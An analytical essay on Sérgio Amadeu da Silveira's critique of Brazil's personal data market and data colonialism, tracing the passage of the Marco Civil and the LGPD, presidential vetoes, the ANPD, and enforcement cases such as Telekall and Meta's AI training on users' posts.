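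Even with perfectly informed consent, people who refuse to share their data keep their own records private but can still be judged by other people's. Suppose 10,000 customers let a bank study their spending, and the bank finds that those in one postcode repay their loans less often. It can then lower the credit limit for everyone in that postcode, including people who shared nothing beyond their address. This supports Silveira's call for public limits on the market and weakens the case for relying mainly on individual consent.

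### From privacy to data colonialism

After the book, Silveira gave more attention to what whole countries lose. *Colonialismo de dados*, a 2021 collection edited by Cassino, Souza and Silveira, contains essays by researchers at the Federal University of ABC. The collection builds on Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who compare the conversion of everyday life into data with the colonial seizure of land and labour. In his chapter, Silveira argues that data colonialism should also, and above all, mean the impoverishment of poorer countries that send out raw data and buy back finished technology.

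Silveira's first example is a R$1.32 billion contract from 2019, awarded without competitive bidding, to move the São Paulo state court's case files to Microsoft's cloud. The National Council of Justice stopped it, mainly because Brazilian courts were supposed to be moving towards a single system. Silveira objects that no newspaper, columnist or member of parliament questioned handing over the records of millions of people, or asked whether the money could have built expertise in Brazil.

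He makes the same objection to the education ministry's decision to put its university admissions system on Microsoft's cloud. The data covered 1.8 million students and included family income, declared colour and disabilities. The ministry expected to save about R$22 million over five years, or roughly R$2.40 per student a year if student numbers stay the same.

Silveira's later chapter *Neocolonialismo ou imperialismo de dados?* adds the example of SouGov, an app for more than a million current and retired federal employees. Its privacy notice stated that IBM would store users' chat messages and use them to train its Watson software. Silveira objects despite this disclosure, because Brazilian civil servants were improving an American company's product when a Brazilian firm or university might have learned from the same conversations. Consent would not remove this objection, since the practice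 harms the country's ability to develop technology as well as the individual user.

Silveira is also more doubtful about legal protection in these later texts. The 2021 chapter does not discuss the LGPD, but it criticises the belief that platforms will honour their contracts even when a foreign court has the final word. Silveira expects the courts of a rich country to favour its own corporations, and he warns that complicated terms permit uses that customers never imagined. He also recalls that Google's Street View cars intercepted data from home Wi-Fi networks, including passwords and emails, which the company at first denied. In the later chapter he calls the platforms new Leviathans, after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state. They ask people to give up privacy for convenience, rather than liberty for safety as in Hobbes, and few states can control them.

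Silveira thinks the ministry's data probably went to servers in the United States, but this is uncertain because Microsoft has had data centres in São Paulo state since 2014. His concern about jurisdiction applies either way, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad.

Silveira's claim that data always flow from south to north is too simple. He quotes a French government report that describes France and the rest of Europe as "cybercolonies" in many respects, and he notes that a Chinese company bought the Brazilian taxi app 99. He also admits that scholars still disagree about whether colonialism is the right word.

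His old concern and his new one are in some tension. In 2016 he and his colleagues warned that Brazil's own security services wanted to restrict privacy as much as possible. A publicly owned data centre would keep money and skills in the country, but it would also put more records within reach of those services. Silveira's answer is democratic control of data by society, not simply ownership by the state. A student whose family income and disability are on file in Brasília would still need a law setting out who may see those records, and an authority willing to enforce it.

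## The book and the making of Brazil's data protection law

Brazil already had some rules on personal data when Silveira wrote his 2016 articles. *Xeque-mate* (Bioni, 2015), a guide that follows the debate up to May 2016, lists separate laws on consumer files, credit records, public information and the internet. The internet law was the Marco Civil of 2014, which Silveira used as the standard for judging the data market.

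### Consent and access logs under the Marco Civil

Article 7 of the Marco Civil entitles users to clear and complete information about what companies do with their data. A company may use the data only for purposes that justify collecting it, are legal, and are specified in its contract or terms of use. It also needs the user's express consent, in a clause set apart from the rest of the contract.

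Silveira concluded in May 2016 that companies were ignoring the separate clause and that using cookies to track people without their consent broke the law. His tracker study cannot prove that companies broke the law, because he ran it eight days before the Marco Civil took effect.

Silveira regarded article 15 as a concession to a conservative Congress. It requires commercial sites and apps to store access logs confidentially for six months. These logs record when each internet address used the service. He feared that companies would sell the logs after six months to cover the cost of storing them. He wanted the decree implementing the law to ban such sales and require the logs to be destroyed.

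The danger was smaller than he thought. Another clause of article 7, which he does not quote, already barred companies from giving access logs to third parties without free, express and informed consent. The decree, issued on 11 May 2016, required companies to delete such data when the legal storage period ended but did not separately ban their sale.

The Marco Civil had two larger gaps. It did not cover data collected offline, such as the tax number a pharmacy asks a customer for at the counter, and it created no specialised authority to check compliance.

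### Three rival bills

By 2016 Congress had three general data protection bills before it. Deputy Milton Monti's bill 4060/2012 was the most favourable to companies. It required consent only for children's data and sensitive data, such as health or religion. For all other data, people could object only after a company had begun using it.

Civil society groups criticized this bill at the Chamber of Deputies in August 2015. Alimonti (2015), speaking for the media-rights collective Intervozes in *Os aspectos da Lei de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, pointed out that the bill would let companies share data with "commercial partners", make people responsible for the accuracy of the data they supplied, and leave industry councils to write the ethical codes. Under these rules, the shop could have passed Renata's browsing data to a partner without asking her. Varon (2015), speaking for the digital rights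 group Coding Rights in *Considerações sobre o PL 4060/12*, added that the bill fell short even of what the Federal Trade Commission had said about data brokers in the United States, which has no general data protection law.

The executive's bill, 5276/2016, began as a 2010 Ministry of Justice draft. The ministry reopened the draft for online comment in 2015 and received 1,856 comments, including 336 about consent and 295 about the definitions of personal and anonymous data. President Dilma Rousseff's government sent the bill to Congress on 12 May 2016, the day the Senate suspended her from office.

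This bill made consent the general rule. Santarém (2017) told a Chamber hearing, in *Definição de Dados Pessoais, Sensíveis e Anonimizados*, that the bill's definition of personal data expressly included identification numbers, location data and electronic identifiers when they related to a person. The definition also covered data that companies used to build a behavioural profile of someone they had not identified. To explain why this matters, Bioni cites press reports of a company that showed more expensive offers to people using Apple computers, whom it did not need to identify.

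Senator Antonio Carlos Valadares had introduced the third bill, 330/2013. The Senate later combined it with two others, one of which came out of a parliamentary inquiry into American spying. The bill also made consent central and set conditions on legitimate interest, the ground that lets a company use data without consent if the person's rights do not outweigh the company's purpose. Monti's bill allowed legitimate interest without such conditions.

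### What business and civil society asked for

At a Senate debate on 17 April 2018, no participant opposed a general data protection law. A month earlier, the press had revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The European Union's new regulation, the GDPR, was about to take effect.

The transcript of the Senado Federal's *48ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2018) shows support for a specialised data protection authority from both business and civil society. Rony Vainzof of FIESP, the São Paulo industry federation, wanted the authority to advise first and fine only as a last resort. Bruno Bioni, who spoke for Lavits, a network of surveillance researchers, wanted fines that matched a company's size and mentioned the European maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover.

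Silveira and Vainzof disagreed more about consent. Vainzof told senators about an American online shop that in 2005 put a US$1,000 prize in its terms of use for anyone who read them. Somebody claimed it only after five months and 3,000 sign-ups. He argued that the law could not rely on consent alone and that legitimate interest should let companies reuse data for new purposes. But if people do not read the terms, that is just as good a reason for the law to limit what companies collect, which is closer to Silveira's position.

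Márcio Cots, representing the e-commerce and internet-of-things associations, asked the Senate to accept even a "merely economic" interest as legitimate, provided it respected fundamental rights. Bioni warned that legitimate interest would be a blank cheque without a proportionality test. He also asked Congress not to include legal grounds that favoured one industry.

Another dispute was over data that anyone can look up, which brokers use heavily. According to Santarém's slides, the telephone companies' association and the operator Vivo counted data as public if people had made it accessible themselves. Internet providers and insurers also counted data that the law requires someone to publish. Under the final text, a company needs no consent for data that a person has "manifestly" made public, but it must still respect that person's rights and the reason the data became available.

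The Chamber approved its version unanimously in May 2018. The vote followed four rounds of talks between business, academics and civil society, according to Congresso em Foco's *Os desafios e a urgência da lei de proteção de dados pessoais*. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 23ª Reunião* (2018) shows that the Senate attached its own bills to the Chamber's. The Senate passed the result on 10 July.

### A law without an authority

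President Michel Temer signed the LGPD on 14 August 2018 but vetoed the articles that created the data protection authority. According to Mondaq's *President Temer Enacted Brazilian Data Protection Law LGPD*, his reason was that only the executive may set up public bodies that add to federal spending. *The presidential vetoes of LGPD*, from the Brazilian internet research institute IRIS, treats the vetoes as the moment when the government stopped listening to civil society. But deputies and senators had openly discussed the constitutional objection in April, so it was not a surprise.

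Temer then created the ANPD himself, by a provisional measure of 28 December 2018. The government's memorandum, *EM nº 00239/2018 MP* (2018), placed it inside the Presidency of the Republic. The ANPD would therefore answer to the head of the federal government, whose databases it had to supervise. Three of its first five directors were military officers, a likely concern for anyone who shared Silveira's worries about the security services.

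Deputy Orlando Silva, who had steered the original bill through the Chamber, also handled the provisional measure, as his *Parecer sobre a Medida Provisória nº 869* records. Congress turned the measure into Law 13.853 of 2019, and the new president, Jair Bolsonaro, vetoed parts of that law too.

Bolsonaro's most important veto concerned fully automated decisions. The July 2018 text let people ask for a human to review such a decision. Temer's measure removed the requirement that the reviewer be human, Congress restored it, and Bolsonaro vetoed it. According to Flowti's *LGPD é alterada e ganha uma Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2019), the government thought human review would make existing business models unworkable. Mayer Brown's *Alterações na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2019) reports that the government also argued that consumer credit would become scarcer and more expensive,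 with effects on inflation and monetary policy. That argument seems exaggerated, because Congress had let the ANPD adapt the requirement to a company's size and number of transactions.

### Did the book influence the law?

There is no good evidence that *Tudo sobre tod@s* influenced Brazil's data protection law (LGPD). A large influence is unlikely, because the executive's bill already contained the law's main ideas in May 2016, 14 months before the book came out.

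Silveira was not among the guests the chair called to the table in the Senate in April 2018, and he is not on the speaker list for the Chamber's seminar of 22 May, a week before the vote. He may still have addressed Congress, since the Chamber's special committee also held 13 public hearings.

Silveira's seat on the Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, is the closest link between the book and the law. In March 2018, while he was a member, the committee publicly urged Congress to prioritise the data protection bills. But the book's argument is hard to recognise in the committee's position. In its note, the committee expressed a consensus that included telephone companies and software firms, and asked for little bureaucracy. Its coordinator told senators that business members feared a new public body would bring new taxes.

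According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 20 de Julho de 2018* (2018), Silveira coordinated the committee's group on the internet and elections, while a separate group handled data protection. Ten days after Temer signed the law, the committee discussed Facebook's removal of pages and profiles. In CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 24 de Agosto de 2018* (2018), Silveira accuses the company of censorship and political persecution. He also complains that Brazilian electoral law lets Facebook and Google influence elections although nobody can inspect how they work. Here he applies the book's theme of corporate opacity to speech rather than to the sale of data.

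CGI.br's *Plantando Sementes* credits the committee's annual privacy seminars with notable improvements to the law's original text. The committee is praising its own work, and the seminars began in 2010, so even if the claim is right, it is little evidence that a book published in 2017 influenced the law.

Similar ideas do not prove that the book influenced the law. Senator Valadares told the Senate about a man who looks up the price of a fridge and then sees advertisements for fridges everywhere. The example fits Silveira's argument, but anyone who used the internet in 2018 could have given it. A University of Brasília dissertation from 2018 does use Silveira's vocabulary, which suggests that academics were reading him. The book was part of the public debate around the law, but there is no evidence that it was a source for the law itself.

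### Silveira's six questions and the text of the law

Silveira's questions about express consent, cookies and service for people who refuse are three of the six he asked in his May 2016 article. The other three are whether companies may use data without a person's knowledge, whether some situations allow use without consent, and whether people may find out that a company holds their data. The LGPD settles most of these questions, often less strictly than he would have wanted.

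The LGPD requires companies to tell people why they use their data, for how long, who controls it and with whom they share it. Companies may withhold trade secrets. The law does not cover public security, national defence or criminal investigation, which it leaves to a separate statute that Congress had still not passed by the end of 2025.

Consent is only one of the ten legal grounds for processing personal data in article 7 of the LGPD. It must be free, informed and unambiguous, and blanket authorisations are void. Bioni's guide ranks types of consent by how much the person must do, and places "unambiguous" one step below "express" because a company may infer unambiguous consent from the context. For general online data, the LGPD's definition is therefore weaker than that of the Marco Civil, which requires express consent.

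Among the other nine grounds, legitimate interest matters most to the data market. Senado Federal's *Parecer nº 129, de 2018* (2018), the text the Senate passed, gives "support and promotion" of the company's activities as an example of such an interest. This is close to what Cots had requested, although the company may use only strictly necessary data and the authority may demand a report on the risks. A shop that sold Renata a pushchair could probably use this ground to send her a catalogue of car seats, since a customer might expect it, but a broker she has never heard of would have a much weaker case.

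Article 7 also allows the use of data for "protection of credit". Bioni had warned against grounds like this, which serve one industry. A credit bureau does not need Renata's consent to calculate her score. In 2019 Congress went further and automatically enrolled consumers in the register of good payers, which had previously required their express authorisation. The credit ground does not cover selling her telephone number to a pushchair manufacturer, the kind of trade at issue in the Serasa case.

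The LGPD does not oblige a company to serve people who refuse to provide their data. A company that makes its service conditional on the data must say so prominently. Consent must still be free, which gives the data protection authority some room to object, but the law does not settle Silveira's question in general.

Brazil's data protection law has no rule on cookies. In 2022 the ANPD published guidance that recommends consent for advertising cookies, but this guidance does not bind companies as a regulation would.

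Congress also narrowed two provisions of the 2016 bill that affected tracking. The final definition of personal data no longer mentions electronic identifiers. Article 12 still covers data used for behavioural profiles, but only if the person is "identified", while the bill had also covered people who were not. A tracking company that knows someone only as browser 481 can argue that the article does not apply. That argument is weak once another company can connect 481 to the person's email address, because the general definition still covers data about anyone who is identifiable.

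On the right to know, the law gives Silveira what he asked for. Anyone may ask a company, free of charge, whether it holds their data. The company must either confirm this at once in simplified form or, within 15 days, send a full statement of where the data came from and why the company uses it. People can also ask which organisations received the data. But they have to know which companies to ask, and few readers of a news site could name the trackers on it.

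The LGPD also deals with the insurers and banks that worried Silveira. If a bank uses software alone to refuse Renata a loan, she may request a review and an explanation of the criteria. Since the 2019 veto, another program may carry out the review. If the bank cites trade secrets to withhold the explanation, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

### Enforcement since 2020

In May 2020, before the LGPD took effect, the Supreme Federal Court suspended a provisional measure that would have made telephone companies give the national statistics agency every customer's name, number and address during the pandemic. The judges treated data protection as a fundamental right in itself. Congress added that right to article 5 of the Constitution in February 2022, so an ordinary law cannot take it away.

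The LGPD came into force in September 2020 and its penalties in August 2021. The ANPD left the Presidency in 2022 and became an autonomous federal body. In September 2025 a provisional measure made it a regulatory agency, and the government put it in charge of enforcing a new law on children's safety online.

The ANPD issued its first fine, of R$14,400, in July 2023 to Telekall Infoservice, a very small data seller. The company had offered election campaigners lists of voters' WhatsApp contacts, with no legal ground for using the data. Albuquerque, Lima and Magalhães (2025), in *O mercado de dados pessoais no Brasil*, analyse the case as one of sanctions law. Public bodies cannot be fined under the LGPD, so the ANPD has given them warnings or, in the case of the social security institute, an order to publicise its violation.

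The law limits fines to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation. Meta, the owner of Facebook, earned about R$50 million worldwide every half hour in 2024. Bioni had asked for penalties in proportion to a company's size, but the ceiling prevents this for the largest companies, which are the ones Silveira wrote about.

The ANPD has had more effect when it has ordered companies to stop. In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train artificial intelligence on Brazilians' public posts, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis. On 2 July the ANPD suspended the practice and set a daily fine of R$50,000 for noncompliance. It objected to the legal basis, the poor information given to users, the obstacles Meta had created for people who wanted to refuse, and the use of children's data. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil that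 month. The daily fine was trivial for such a company, so the suspension itself must have mattered more.

On 30 August the ANPD let Meta resume after the company agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out form and exclude posts by people under 18. The authority was stricter with Tools for Humanity in January 2025, ordering it to stop paying Brazilians for iris scans because the money could keep their consent from being freely given.

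### Does the law legitimise the data market?

Some critics say that the LGPD makes the data market respectable instead of restraining it. Morellato and Santos, in *Capitalismo de vigilância e a Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, examine the law using the idea of "surveillance capitalism", business that profits from recording and predicting behaviour. They focus on consent, legitimate interest and anonymisation, which give companies the most room to argue that they may keep using personal data. Silva, Scherf and Silva, in *The Right to Data Protection versus "Security"*, look for contradictions in the law's language of rights. An obvious candidate is the law's exclusion of policing and defence.

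The critics' best evidence is the change from the Marco Civil, which required express consent for the use of online data, to the LGPD, which gave companies nine other legal grounds for using it. The Meta case fits the same pattern. Two months after the suspension, the company was again training its systems on Brazilians' posts with a regulator's approval, including posts by people who had not opted out.

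Defenders of the LGPD can answer that the older rule was stricter in its wording than in practice. Silveira complained in 2016 that companies ignored it. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor writing in Cetic.br's *Privacidade e dados pessoais* (2019), describes the earlier sectoral laws as a patchwork that the LGPD replaced with general rules. She also notes that recent data protection laws place more responsibility on companies, which are better able than individuals to reduce the risks. This is an advantage over a system in which protection depends on whether users read the terms.

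Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, reported in July 2018 that the bill would restrict the trade in personal information between companies. This has proved partly right, as the LGPD restricts the sale of records much more than the sale of access to audiences. Someone who sells lists of names and telephone numbers now needs a legal ground that is difficult to find, as Telekall discovered. A platform that keeps its users' data and sells advertisers access to an audience segment can find a legal ground much more easily, because its users have accepted its terms and it can claim a legitimate interest in promoting its business.
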